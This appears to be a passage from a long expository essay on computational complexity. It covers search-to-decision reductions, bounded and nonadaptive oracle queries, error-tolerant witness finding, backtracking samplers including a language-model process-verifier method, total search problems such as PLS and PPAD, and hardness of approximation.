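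*On Bounded Queries and Approximation* (Chang, Gasarch and Lund, 2007) proves that, for a closely related task, no scheme can use fewer questions than binary search. The task is to find how many of r formulas F1, …, Fr are satisfiable, when each is satisfiable only if the one before it is. There are r + 1 possible counts, from 0 to r, but a procedure that asks fewer than log(r + 1) questions can end in at most r ways. If r grows no faster than log n, we can run through all of them, find a count z that never comes up, and conclude that z is wrong.

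That small piece of information would be enough to solve SAT. Setting the variables of a formula one by one produces a tree of simplified formulas, and we choose F1, …, Fr so that each lies below the previous one on a single path. If the count is not z, then Fz and F(z+1) are either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable, so we can replace Fz with F(z+1). If z is 0, F1 is satisfiable and we are done. If z is r, Fr is unsatisfiable and we delete it. We repeat this until every path is shorter than r. The tree is then small enough to check every leaf in polynomial time, so P = NP. The proof allows questions to any oracle.

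Rougher values take fewer questions. To state the size of the largest clique within a factor of 2, we only have to find out which of the ranges 1–2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on contains it. For a network of 2^20 nodes (about a million), binary search over the ranges takes this many questions:

| Required accuracy | Ranges to choose from | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| exact | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| within a factor of 2 | 20 | 5 |
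| within a factor of 32 | 4 | 2 |
| within a factor of 1,024 | 2 | 1 |

Chang and colleagues prove that no procedure can save more than a constant number of these questions unless P = NP. *A Machine Model for the Complexity of NP-Approximation Problems* (Chang, 2007) puts the constant at just under 6 under a slightly stronger assumption, so the lower bound matters only for networks much larger than this one.

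The same paper compares estimating the size of the largest clique with finding its members. Five answers give the size within a factor of 2, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can use so few answers to produce a clique at least half as large as the largest. Chang shows that a nondeterministic machine, which can guess a solution and then check it, can produce such a clique with only log log n questions plus a constant. It uses the answers to learn how large a clique to look for and then guesses the members.

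### Questions fixed in advance

The questions in the SAT reduction are adaptive, so we need each answer before we can write the next question. If we could fix all the questions beforehand, a predictor could answer them at the same time.

When there is only one witness, we can find it by asking, for each position i, "Is there a witness whose i-th bit is 1?" When there are several, the answers may combine bits from different witnesses. For example, if the witnesses are 01 and 10, both answers are yes, which gives 11, and 11 is not a witness.

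In 1986 Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani found a way to reduce the witnesses to one, which theorists call isolation. We choose some of the positions at random and keep only the witnesses with an even number of 1s there. The example has two witnesses, 01 and 10, and four such conditions. Requiring the first bit to be 0 leaves only 01, and requiring the second to be 0 leaves only 10. The condition on both bits together leaves neither witness, and the condition on no bits leaves both. So half of the possible conditions isolate a witness.

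A random condition usually eliminates about half of the witnesses. If there are about 2^j witnesses, j conditions leave roughly one. We don't know j, so we try every number of conditions from 0 to n. Valiant and Vazirani proved that if we apply a random sequence of n conditions one at a time, the chance that exactly one witness is left at some stage is at least 1/4.

Ben-David, Chor, Goldreich and Luby built a search procedure on this in 1992. For every j from 0 to n and every position i, we ask whether some witness meets the first j conditions and has a 1 in position i. That is about n² questions, none of which depends on an earlier answer. We then read off one candidate for each j from the answers and check it. The chance that ten random sequences of conditions all fail is at most (3/4)^10, or about 6%. For a formula with 100 variables, ten sequences take about 100,000 questions, whereas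 the adaptive procedure takes 100.

Chen and Toda use the same idea to find a best solution with one round of questions. For every possible value v, they ask whether a solution with value v exists, and at the same time they ask all the isolation questions about solutions with that value. They then find the best v for which a solution exists and use only the answers about that value. For the largest clique, this multiplies the number of questions by about n. The method works only when the number of possible values is polynomial, so it doesn't cover delivery rounds with long distances.

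### Why n² questions are necessary

In *Query Complexity and Error Tolerance of Witness Finding Algorithms*, Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe prove that nonadaptive procedures cannot close the gap between n and n² questions. The witnesses form a hidden set W of n-bit strings, and each question asks whether a chosen set Q of strings contains a witness. Any nonadaptive procedure that finds a witness with constant probability, whatever W is, needs on the order of n² questions.

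To prove this, they choose a number K between 1 and n at random and then put each string into the witness set W with probability 2^(−K). If a question asks whether a set of 2^q strings contains a witness, the answer is almost certainly yes when K is well below q and almost certainly no when K is well above q. It is uncertain only for the few values of K close to q, so an answer carries on the order of 1/n of a bit of information, averaged over the n values of K. But naming a witness takes close to n bits. If the number of questions grows more slowly than n², the procedure's output nearly always comes from a fairly short list of strings that doesn't depend on W, and W is usually too sparse to contain any of them.

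An adaptive procedure avoids this limit because it can use its early answers to estimate how large W is, then choose questions whose answers are still uncertain.

Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe (2016), in *The Query Complexity of Witness Finding*, extend the lower bound to all questions of NP type, meaning those where a "yes" has a short proof that refers to W. Other yes/no questions can do better. For example, we could ask for each i, "Does the first witness in dictionary order have a 1 in position i?" The n answers give every bit of a witness, even if we fix all the questions in advance. A "yes" to one of these questions has no short proof, because it would have to show that no earlier witness exists. Similarly, n one-bit predictors that each report whether an optimizer's final solution contains a particular item would together specify that solution. No isolation is necessary because all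 the predictors are about the same solution.

If the final output is only one bit, a few adaptive questions can replace a large batch. Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 NP questions at once and then outputs yes or no. By binary search, ten adaptive questions determine how many of the 1,000 have the answer yes. If the number is 417, we then ask whether there are 417 questions with witnesses such that the procedure outputs yes when given yes for those questions and no for the rest. Only 417 questions have witnesses, so any such set must contain all of them, and the answer to this eleventh question is the procedure's output.

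Jenner and Torán's *Computing Functions with Parallel Queries to NP* attributes the difficulty of longer outputs to communication, because O(log n) answers carry too few bits. It proves that if O(log n) adaptive answers could always replace a batch of polynomially many, SAT could be solved in 2^(n^O(1/log log n)) steps, far fewer than even the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 take.

### The time it takes to write the questions

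Each question in the SAT reduction is a whole formula, so n questions about formulas of length n take about n² steps just to write down. A faster reduction might run in quasi-linear time, which is n multiplied by some fixed power of log n. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar prove in *On Quasilinear Time Complexity Theory* that SAT has no quasi-linear search-to-decision reduction unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that takes 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c.

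The guessing argument shows why. A procedure that runs in quasi-linear time can write only (log n)^c questions longer than n/2, so we can try all possible answers to them. For shorter questions, we call the whole method again. The length at least halves each time, so there are at most about log n levels of calls, and the total time is still of the form 2^((log n)^c), with a larger c. One of the runs uses only correct answers, and if the formula is satisfiable, that run produces an assignment we can check.

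Naik and colleagues also show that the quadratic time of the standard reduction is essentially the best possible if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true.

### Wrong yes/no answers

A single wrong answer can make the SAT procedure fail. In the example with formula F, suppose the oracle wrongly answers no when we ask about x1 = 0. We then set x1 = 1, and no values of the other variables can make F true. The final assignment fails the check, so we learn that some answer was wrong but not which one.

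If each of the n answers is wrong with probability at most 1/(10n), the chance of any error is at most 10%. For 1,000 variables, this allows one wrong answer in 10,000. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps only if the errors vary between attempts. A trained network with fixed weights and no randomness repeats the same answer, so voting can't correct its errors.

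The error model of Kawachi and colleagues covers fixed errors of this kind. An opponent chooses which questions the oracle gets wrong, up to a fraction ε of all the questions the procedure might ask. The procedure chooses its questions at random to protect against these errors. The isolation procedure of Ben-David and colleagues needs all of its roughly n² answers to be right, so it tolerates an error rate on the order of 1/n².

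Kawachi and colleagues raise this to the order of 1/n, still with about n² questions. They replace the n bits of the isolated witness with the bits of a longer codeword, from which we can recover the witness even if a small constant fraction of the bits is wrong. In their code, exactly half the bits of every codeword are 1s. None of the answers should therefore be yes if no witness meets the random conditions, half should be if one does, and clearly more than half should be if two or more do, because different codewords have their 1s in different places. We can tell from the share of yes answers whether the isolation worked, even if some answers are wrong. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of more than 0.13, and we can repeat it with new random conditions until a candidate passes the check.

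Much higher error rates are tolerable if there is only one witness. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that the answers may then be wrong almost half the time. Each question names a set of positions and asks whether the witness has an odd number of 1s there. If the oracle is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε of these questions, the procedure works as follows:

1. Choose t random sets of positions, with 2^t on the order of n/ε². For each set, guess whether the witness has an odd or even number of 1s there. Try all 2^t combinations of guesses.
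2. Combine the sets in every possible way, keeping the positions that occur in an odd number of the combined sets. This gives about 2^t new sets, and the guesses determine whether the number of 1s in each is odd or even.
3. To find bit i, add position i to each combined set (or remove it if it is already there) and ask the oracle about the changed set. If the answer differs from the guess for the unchanged set, count this as a vote that bit i is 1. Otherwise count it as a vote for 0.
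4. Take the majority for each bit.

If the guesses are right, each vote is correct whenever the oracle's answer is, so slightly more than half of the votes should be correct. With this many votes, the majority has a good chance of being correct for every bit. The procedure makes on the order of n²/ε² queries and produces a list of about n/ε² candidates that includes the witness. The guessing argument applies here too, since t is only O(log n) as long as ε is not too small.

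If there were several witnesses, the answer to nearly every question would be yes, because at least one of them would have an odd number of 1s in the chosen positions.

Kawachi and colleagues show that on the order of n/ε² questions are necessary, even if each question can depend on earlier answers, and that this many are enough if there is no limit on the time spent computing the list. The number grows as 1/ε² because unreliable answers carry little information. An answer that is right 60% of the time carries at most about 0.03 bits, so finding a 100-bit witness takes at least about 3,400 answers.

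### Predictors that are right on most random instances

*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes a result by Ben-David and colleagues on turning decision methods that work on most instances into search methods that do too. Suppose some method correctly decides most random instances of one NP-complete problem, namely whether a given nondeterministic program accepts a given input within t steps. Then for every search problem in NP whose instances come from a distribution that a computer can calculate quickly, there is a fast method that almost always finds a solution if one exists.

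This is closer to what we could hope for from a real predictor, but the instances are still artificial. According to Bogdanov and Trevisan, nobody had found the right techniques to apply the theory to natural problems with natural distributions.

Some reductions stay within one natural family of random instances. Kühnemann, Polak and Rosen (2025) give one in *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* for a problem with k collections of n binary vectors. A solution consists of one vector from each collection such that, in every coordinate, at least one of the chosen vectors has a 0. They plant a solution in random vectors by changing a few entries, so that any k − 1 of the planted vectors have exactly the same distribution as ordinary random ones.

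To find the planted vectors, we replace half of one collection with new random vectors and use the decision method to test whether the instance still has a solution. If we replaced a planted vector, the result looks like an instance with no planted solution, and the answer should be no. Otherwise the answer should be yes. Each answer halves the number of candidates, so with two collections of 1,000 vectors, about 20 tests are enough to find the planted pair among the million possible pairs. If the decision method is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of failure is at most about 20%. In general, the error rate has to be below about 1/log n.

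A second version of the reduction tolerates a small constant error rate, however large n is. It replaces a random selection of vectors many times and counts, for each original vector, how often the answer was yes while that vector was still in place. The planted vectors have the highest counts. (The refutation of the strong exponential-time hypothesis removed part of the reason for believing that these instances are hard, but the reduction doesn't depend on it.)

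With enough data, even a very weak predictor can be useful. In a random local function, each output bit comes from applying the same rule to a few randomly chosen input bits. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (Tan and Vasudevan, 2026) shows how to turn a method that distinguishes m output bits from random bits with a small advantage ε into one that recovers the n input bits. The recovery method needs about m(n/ε)² output bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, and succeeds with probability on the order of ε.

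To test whether two input bits are equal, the reduction randomly exchanges references to one bit with references to the other in the function's description. If the bits are equal, the output still fits the description. If they differ, the output looks slightly more like noise, and the distinguishing method detects this slightly more often than chance. The reduction needs so much output because it has to measure this tiny difference for every bit.

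### Slightly wrong values

Answers to value questions can also be nearly right. Suppose a predictor's estimates are always between 99% and 100% of the best value, which is an estimation ratio of 0.99. We build a solution through 100 choices, each between two options. At every choice, we ask the predictor for the best value still possible with each option and take the option with the higher estimate.

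Let V be the best value still possible before a choice. One of the options preserves V, so its estimate is at least 0.99V. The option we take has an estimate at least that high, and since estimates never exceed the true value, it preserves at least 0.99V. After 100 choices, we are sure of only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the best value.

The loss can be this large. Suppose each wrong choice lowers the best achievable value by 1%, and the predictor estimates the wrong option's value exactly but the right option's value 1% too low. The two estimates are then equal, and if we break every tie the wrong way, we end up with 37% of the best value after 100 choices. To guarantee 90% after the same number of choices, we would need a predictor with an error of at most about 0.1%.

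Only uneven errors cause this problem. If every estimate were exactly 1% too low, all the comparisons would still be correct and we would find a best solution. We can tell when the search has failed, because our solution falls far short of the predictor's initial estimate, which was at least 99% of the best value. But we can't tell which of the 100 choices to undo.

### Repairing rough counts by backtracking

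For counting problems, one way of undoing choices provably works. The earlier method of sampling satisfying assignments one variable at a time relies on exact counts. If the counts are rough, the errors compound as they do for best values. Suppose the satisfying assignments of a formula are 00, 01 and 10. Two have x1 = 0 and one has x1 = 1, but a predictor estimates these counts as 1 and 2. Sampling with the estimates gives 10 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third.

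In 1989 Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum replaced this one-way procedure with a random walk that can go back. The walk moves on the tree of partial assignments. Each link from a partial assignment to a longer one has a weight, which is the estimated number of satisfying assignments that extend the longer one. For complete assignments we can check the count, so the weight is exactly 1 or 0. At each step, the walk follows one of the links at its current position, with probability proportional to the link's weight, and the link back up is among them. In the example, after setting x1 = 1, the walk goes back with probability 2/3 and on to 10 with probability 1/3. (At every step, the walk also stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it would alternate forever between odd and even levels of the tree.)

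In the long run, such a walk visits each position in proportion to the total weight of its links. Every satisfying assignment has one link, with weight 1, so all are equally likely, however wrong the counts higher up are. In the example, the walk spends a quarter of its time at complete assignments, divided equally among the three. Errors in the counts affect only how long the walk takes to settle.

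*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this walk to language models. A process verifier is a program, often a trained network, that scores unfinished text. Ideally, its score is the average final score the text would get if the language model completed it many times. The usual method writes one token (a piece of text) at a time, favours continuations with high scores, and never deletes anything.

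In one example, the model writes random strings of a, b and c, and the task is to produce strings without c, all with equal probability. The verifier is perfect except that it slightly overrates strings ending in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the one-way method chooses a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 10,000 letters then has about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, while random variation would normally change the count by only about 50. In another example, the verifier's scores are correct but arrive one step late. The one-way method then gets no guidance, because the score doesn't depend on the token it is choosing. A method that can go back can still use the late score to delete a bad token.

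The VGB algorithm adds backward steps as Sinclair and Jerrum did. Suppose the scores of unfinished texts are correct within a factor of 1 + ε and those of finished texts are exact. For texts of H tokens, the walk then comes as close as we like to the desired distribution in about H²(1 + ε)^4 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Scores that are wrong by up to a factor of 2 therefore multiply the number of steps by at most 16, whatever the length of the text. The walk may stop at an unfinished text, so we may have to repeat it on the order of H times.

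This guarantee requires the scores to be roughly right for every unfinished text. If they are right only on average over the desired texts, Rohatgi and colleagues prove the weaker result that VGB gives most desired texts a probability not too far below the correct one. They also prove that limiting the scores' absolute error, rather than their ratio to the true value, is not enough for any efficient algorithm.

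In experiments with trained verifiers, VGB came closer to the desired distribution than the one-way method on the task with a, b and c, and its advantage grew with string length. In another experiment, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB reproduced the desired mix of test-case lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but the two methods did about equally well on the mix of data types. VGB usually needed more computation, but it found correct answers faster than the one-way method on a task where the verifier's useful feedback came late.

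Backtracking has no comparable guarantee for best values, because a best value can depend on a single completion among exponentially many. A count is a sum over all completions, so a random walk has a good chance of finding a solution in a branch with a high count, even if that count is only roughly estimated.

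## Problems where a solution is known to exist but is hard to find

The SAT procedure depends on an oracle that sometimes answers no. In a total search problem, every instance has a solution, so the answer to "Is there a solution?" is always yes and doesn't help us find one.

*The Relative Complexity of NP Search Problems* (Beame, Cook and colleagues, 1995) describes an example that relies on counting. Take the numbers 2, 3 and 5, multiply any selection of them (the empty selection counts as 1), and divide by 7. The remainder is always between 1 and 6. There are eight selections and only six possible remainders, so at least two selections must leave the same remainder. Here 3 and 2 × 5 both leave 3. The same argument shows that a match exists for a hundred-digit prime and a few hundred numbers, but finding one is then at least as hard as computing discrete logarithms, which several encryption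 systems rely on being hard.

The class TFNP contains the total search problems, meaning those that always have a solution, whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* (Harsha, Mitropolsky and Rosen, 2022) cites a theorem by Megiddo and Papadimitriou that if any of these problems is NP-hard, every "no" answer in NP has a short proof. Suppose a fast procedure could solve SAT by asking for solutions to instances of a TFNP problem. For an unsatisfiable formula, the list of those solutions would be a short proof, because anyone could check them and rerun the procedure with them to confirm that it answers "no". Most theorists doubt that such short proofs always exist, so they expect TFNP problems to be easier than SAT, though not necessarily easy.

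Theorists also doubt that TFNP has a hardest problem to which all the others reduce, according to *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025). They therefore group total problems by the argument that shows a solution exists.

### Why factors, local optima and equilibria exist

In factoring, we are given a whole number and must either report that it is prime or find a factor other than 1 and itself. A correct answer always exists. We can easily determine that 8,633 has such a factor, but finding that it equals 89 × 97 takes more work. For a number of n bits, the best published method for ordinary computers takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. That is far fewer than 2^n but more than any polynomial in n.

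A cut divides the nodes of a network into two groups, and its value is the total weight of the links between the groups. A cut is locally optimal if moving a single node to the other group never raises its value. Suppose four nodes A, B, C and D form a ring, in that order, with links of weight 1. Putting A and B in one group and C and D in the other gives a cut of value 2. Moving any node cuts one link and restores another, so the value stays at 2 and the cut is locally optimal, although grouping A with C and B with D gives a value of 4.

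A locally optimal cut must exist. If we start with any cut and keep making moves that raise its value, we never return to an earlier cut, and there are finitely many cuts, so we eventually stop at one that no move improves. This takes at most as many moves as there are links if every link has weight 1, but it can take exponentially many if the weights have many digits. The class PLS, for "polynomial local search", contains the total problems with this structure, in which each step raises a bounded score. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a locally optimal cut is as hard as any problem in PLS.

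A Nash equilibrium of a game is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody can gain by changing only their own. A strategy may assign probabilities to several actions. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium. One version of the proof uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities slightly towards actions that would do better against the other players' current strategies. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some combination of strategies unchanged, and that combination is an equilibrium.

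Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, but it doesn't provide a fast way to find one. The search can be recast as a problem about an enormous network of one-way paths. Each node has at most one link in and one link out, and we can quickly look up both. We know a node where one path begins. That path must end somewhere, but it may be exponentially long. PPAD is the class of search problems that always have a solution and reduce to finding any other node where a path begins or ends in such a network. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, building on work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, proved in 2006 that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

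### Choosing the yes/no question

We can still find solutions to these problems with yes/no answers if we ask more than whether a solution exists. To factor a number, we can ask "Is there a factor between 2 and k?" The smallest factor of 8,633 is at most 92, because 93² is larger than 8,633. In a binary search, we ask about k = 47, 70, 81 and 87 (no each time), 90 and 89 (yes) and 88 (no), so the smallest factor is 89. For a 2,048-bit number, about 1,024 answers are enough.

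These questions are about as hard as factoring itself. A fast way to answer them would let us factor numbers quickly, and anyone who knows all the prime factors can answer every one of them. A similar method works for encrypted messages. We already know that an encrypted text has an original, so we learn nothing by asking whether one exists. But *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* explains that if we treat messages as numbers and can find out whether the original is above or below any number we choose, we can recover it by binary search.

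For equilibria, the obvious yes-or-no question is whether a game has an equilibrium in which a player earns at least a given amount, but this question is much too hard. Suppose two firms each choose between two technical standards. Both earn 2 if they choose the first, both earn 1 if they choose the second, and both earn nothing if they choose differently. Agreeing on either standard is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each firm chooses the first standard with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average. If the question is whether the first firm earns at least 1.5 in some equilibrium, the answer is yes, because it earns 2 when both choose the first standard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that this kind of question is NP-complete for two-player games in general.

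An oracle for Gilboa and Zemel's question is enough to find an equilibrium, because it can answer any question in NP, including whether a solution begins with a given string of bits. But it could also solve SAT and the delivery problem. For cuts, a similar question is "Is there a locally optimal cut with a value of at least k?" The best cut is locally optimal, so the answer is the same as for "Is there any cut with a value of at least k?", which is also NP-complete. In both cases, the yes/no question is probably harder than finding a solution.

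We can always find a solution by asking yes/no questions about whether any solution begins with a given string of bits. But these questions can be much harder to answer than the search problem is to solve. In an artificial example, given a formula, let a solution be either a string of zeros or a 1 followed by a satisfying assignment. Finding a solution is trivial because the string of zeros always works, but asking whether any solution begins with 1 is the same as asking whether the formula is satisfiable.

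In *The Complexity of Finding Additional Solutions*, Farhat (2026) constructs a total problem with a similar gap. Finding a first solution is easy, and so is finding another when any fixed number are already known. But if the list of known solutions can have any length, finding one that isn't on it is as hard as any search problem in NP.

Factoring avoids this difficulty because we can ask about something unique, either the smallest prime factor or the complete list of prime factors in ascending order. If the solution is unique, producing it proves whether or not it begins with 1. If there are many solutions, finding one that doesn't begin with 1 doesn't prove that none of them does. For equilibria, we could instead ask about the one that a given program finds. Those questions are no harder than running the program, but the answers describe only the equilibrium it finds, not equilibria in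 general.

Some total problems may have no decision (yes/no) problem of the same difficulty. Beame and colleagues prove that when every computer has access to a certain kind of oracle, PPAD and several related classes each contain a standard search problem that isn't equivalent to any decision problem. This doesn't settle the matter for ordinary computers, but any proof that these search problems do have equivalent decision problems would have to use methods that fail in the presence of such an oracle.

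### Formulas that are obviously satisfiable

Total problems also give rise to SAT instances for which existence is obvious but an assignment is hard to find. A theorem that goes back to Allan Borodin and Alan Demers (1976) states that, if P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, there is a set of formulas with three properties: a computer can quickly recognize whether a formula belongs to the set, every formula in it is satisfiable, and no polynomial-time method finds satisfying assignments for all of them. (A related result by Valiant dates from the same year, and the theorem's usual form seems to be due to Juris Hartmanis.)

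The class coNP contains the yes/no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The assumption is therefore that for some problem, both answers have short proofs but no fast method can tell which is correct. Deciding whether a number N has a factor between 2 and k is a likely example. The list of N's prime factors proves the answer either way, so if factoring is hard, the assumption holds.

Hemaspaandra and Narváez (2016), in *The Opacity of Backbones*, use a construction that makes the idea of the proof easy to see. For given N and k, we write one formula whose satisfying assignments are proofs of "yes" and another whose satisfying assignments are proofs of "no". We then combine them with a new variable z:

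(z and the "yes" formula) or (not z and the "no" formula).

Either N has a factor up to k or it doesn't, so the combined formula is always satisfiable. We can recognize such a formula by reading off N and k, rebuilding the formula from them, and checking that the two match. But any satisfying assignment gives the value of z, which tells us whether N has a factor up to k. A fast method for finding satisfying assignments would therefore let us factor numbers quickly.

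The variable z is forced, meaning it has the same value in every satisfying assignment, but finding that value is as hard as answering the original question. Hemaspaandra and Narváez also construct formulas in which at least 49% of the variables are forced, although no fast method can always name even 2% that are. If factoring is hard for many numbers, these formulas are hard almost as often as factoring is.

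This is consistent with the search-to-decision reduction for SAT. The reduction sets z = 0 in the formula and checks whether the new formula is satisfiable, but the new formula no longer belongs to the recognizable set. A predictor tested only on formulas in the set could always output "yes" and be correct, yet be useless for finding an assignment.

Adding a few bits to its output wouldn't help much either. In *Easy Sets and Hard Certificate Schemes*, Hemaspaandra, Rothe and Wechsung relate the difficulty of finding solutions to the length of their shortest descriptions. By the guessing argument, some formulas in the Borodin–Demers set have no satisfying assignment that we could quickly reconstruct from the formula and O(log n) extra bits.

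A similar gap can occur in elections. *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton, 2012) shows that if P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, there are voting systems in which it is easy to tell whether a voter can make a candidate win, but hard to find the vote that does it. These systems are artificial, because their rules for choosing a winner contain puzzles from the Borodin–Demers set.

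Under any voting system, if we can efficiently decide whether removing voters can change the result, we can also efficiently find which voters to remove. We can remove one voter and check whether the remaining permitted removals are still enough. This is the same decision problem on a smaller election, so we can build the list of removals one voter at a time.

### Predictors that cannot prove their answers

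The Borodin–Demers theorem depends on what we accept as a solution. A factor proves that a number is not prime, but so does the record of a fast primality test, which is easy to produce. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (1992), Bellare and Goldwasser therefore look for a yes/no problem in NP for which every kind of checkable proof is hard to find, even with an oracle that answers the yes/no question.

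"The Complexity of Decision Versus Search" shows that if EE ≠ NEE, some NP problem has no polynomial-time reduction from search to decision. EE is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in 2^(c·2^n) steps on n-bit inputs, for some constant c, and NEE is the class whose "yes" answers it can check in that time. The proof takes a problem that is in NEE but not in EE and adds zeros to each k-bit instance until it is 2^(2^k) bits long. The time limits are polynomial in this new length, so the padded problem is in NP but not in P. Very few strings are padded this way, and only those can have the answer yes. Instances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits grow to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 bits, so there are only 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 such strings of up to 65,536 bits.

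In general, a polynomial-time procedure can ask only O(log n) questions about the padded problem whose answers aren't obviously no. If search reduced to decision, trying every combination of those answers would therefore solve the padded problem in polynomial time. But the padded problem isn't in P, so search doesn't reduce to decision.

The padded problem can't be NP-complete, because search reduces to decision for every NP-complete problem. No one knows whether P ≠ NP alone would be enough to prove the theorem. Bellare and Goldwasser report that Impagliazzo and Sudan reached the same conclusion from a different assumption, NE ≠ coNE, which means that the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in 2^(cn) steps are not the same as the problems whose "no" answers it can check in that time.

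The theorem also limits what someone with a correct predictor can prove. Suppose a person has an ordinary computer and a device that always answers a yes/no question correctly, and wants to convince a sceptic that an answer is "yes". They can do this with a single written proof for every "yes" instance exactly when search reduces to decision. For the padded problem, they can have the right answer every time but no feasible way to write down a proof.

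A conversation can sometimes test a claim better than a written proof can. A number x that has no common factor with N is a square modulo N if some y² leaves the same remainder as x when divided by N. To test a claim that x is not a square, the sceptic secretly chooses a random r, tosses a coin to decide between r² and x·r², sends the claimant the remainder modulo N, and asks which it was. If x isn't a square, r² is a square and x·r² isn't, so a claimant who can recognise squares can answer correctly. If x is a square, both are random squares and the claimant can only guess. A false claim survives 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million.

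All known methods of proving that x is a square for general N need more than the device, such as the factors of N or a suitable y. Bellare and Goldwasser found a method that needs only the device when N is a product of a fixed number of different odd primes. With two primes, the non-squares fall into three classes, and the product of two numbers is a square exactly when both belong to the same class or both are squares. The claimant uses the device to find one number from each class. Then x is a square if its product with each of the three numbers is a non-square. The proof consists of nine claims that some number is not a square, and the claimant can prove each by conversation.

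However, Bellare and Goldwasser prove that conversation doesn't help with every problem in NP, under the stronger assumption that even randomized algorithms can't solve everything in NEE within the time limits of EE. In a valid proof system, a false claim almost never convinces the sceptic, whatever answers the claimant's device gives. So we can simulate the conversation with every possible combination of answers, as in the argument about written proofs. Under the same assumption, Bellare and Goldwasser also find a problem in NP for which no fast program can check a predictor's answers by asking it further questions.

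The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not refute any of these assumptions. Refuting P ≠ NP ∩ coNP or EE ≠ NEE would require polynomial-time algorithms for whole classes of problems, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are much slower than that. A fast factoring method would remove a major reason to believe P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, but the assumption could still be true because of other problems. A proof that P = NP would refute both assumptions.

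### Solving a problem through smaller instances

The SAT oracle's "no" answers also matter for self-reducibility. If we could ask only for assignments of satisfiable formulas, we wouldn't know whether we could set x1 to 0 or to 1 before asking. *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (Gajulapalli, Ghentiyala and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other self-reduction works under this restriction unless every "no" answer to an NP problem has a short proof.

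In a total problem, every smaller instance has a solution, so this obstacle disappears. Harsha and colleagues prove that every self-reducible problem in TFNP belongs to PLS. A self-reduction gives an algorithm that solves an instance by calling itself on smaller ones. We can describe the algorithm's state at any moment by listing the instances in progress and the solutions found so far. Because those solutions are checkable, we can tell whether a state belongs to the run without rerunning the algorithm. If we score each state by how far the run has progressed, every step raises the score until the algorithm finishes. Finding the final state is therefore a local search problem, even though the run may be exponentially long.

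If a self-reducible problem has unique solutions, it belongs to UEOPL, a much smaller class inside both PLS and PPAD. Factoring would therefore be in UEOPL if the ability to factor all smaller numbers let us factor a number in polynomial time. Nobody has shown that factoring is even in PPAD, which Harsha and colleagues regard as evidence against such a self-reduction. The converse of their theorem, that every problem in PLS is self-reducible, is also doubtful. Gajulapalli and colleagues show that some of the hardest problems in PLS are not self-reducible unless every problem in PLS has a polynomial-time algorithm.

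Factoring suggests that search can reduce to decision without self-reducibility, since binary search changes only the limit k, not N. Theorists have proved that if E ≠ NE, some problem in NP has one of these properties but not the other. E and NE are defined like EE and NEE, but with a limit of 2^(cn) steps.

Under this assumption, there is a sequence of yes/no questions, one for each n, that no method can answer in time polynomial in n itself (rather than in the number of digits in n), even though every "yes" answer has a short proof. For each n, we write a block consisting of a 1 followed by the proof that comes last in dictionary order, or only zeros if the answer is no. These blocks joined together form an infinite binary fraction r. The new decision problem is whether a given binary fraction x is at most r. A witness for "yes" is a list of valid blocks that forms a number at least as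 large as x, and we can find one by using binary search to compute the digits of r.

If this problem had the either/or structure of SAT, we could replace the question about x with questions about two smaller instances. If either of their fractions is at most r, then the lower one is, so we could always follow the lower one without branching. The problem would then be in P, and so would the original questions. A longer argument rules out other forms of self-reduction.

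The questions in this search also have to be adaptive. If we fix m fractions in advance and sort them, the answers are yes up to some point and no after it. There are only m + 1 such patterns, so we could try them all without an oracle.

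## Hardness of approximation: when a rough value is as hard to predict as an exact one

For many NP-hard problems, a rough predictor of the best value is about as hard to build as an exact one. A fast method that always came within 12% of the best value, or for some problems within a factor of 1,000, would decide SAT, and we could use it to find exact solutions. A rough predictor still looks like a poor direct guide for a search, because errors of 1% in predicted values can compound over a long series of choices.

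### Telling two kinds of map apart

Suppose direct roads connect some pairs of n towns. It is NP-complete to decide whether a van can visit every town once and return using only direct roads. We can assign a length of 1 km to each direct road and 1,000n km to every other connection. If a round trip on direct roads exists, the shortest round trip is n km long. Otherwise, every round trip includes at least one long connection, so the shortest is longer than 1,000n km. Even if a predictor sometimes overestimates the shortest length by a factor of up to 1,000, we can still use its prediction to tell whether a round trip on direct roads exists.

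Theorists call this kind of task a gap problem. The solver must distinguish instances with a high best value from instances with a much lower one (or the reverse when smaller values are better, as here). Any answer is acceptable for instances in between.

The table creates a large gap because we can set the penalty for using a missing road as high as we like. With clauses, the gap can be small. An unsatisfiable formula with 1,000 clauses may have an assignment that satisfies 999 of them, so only a predictor accurate to about 0.1% can distinguish it from a satisfiable formula. The PCP theorem provides a way to translate an unsatisfiable formula into one where every assignment fails at least a fixed share of the clauses.

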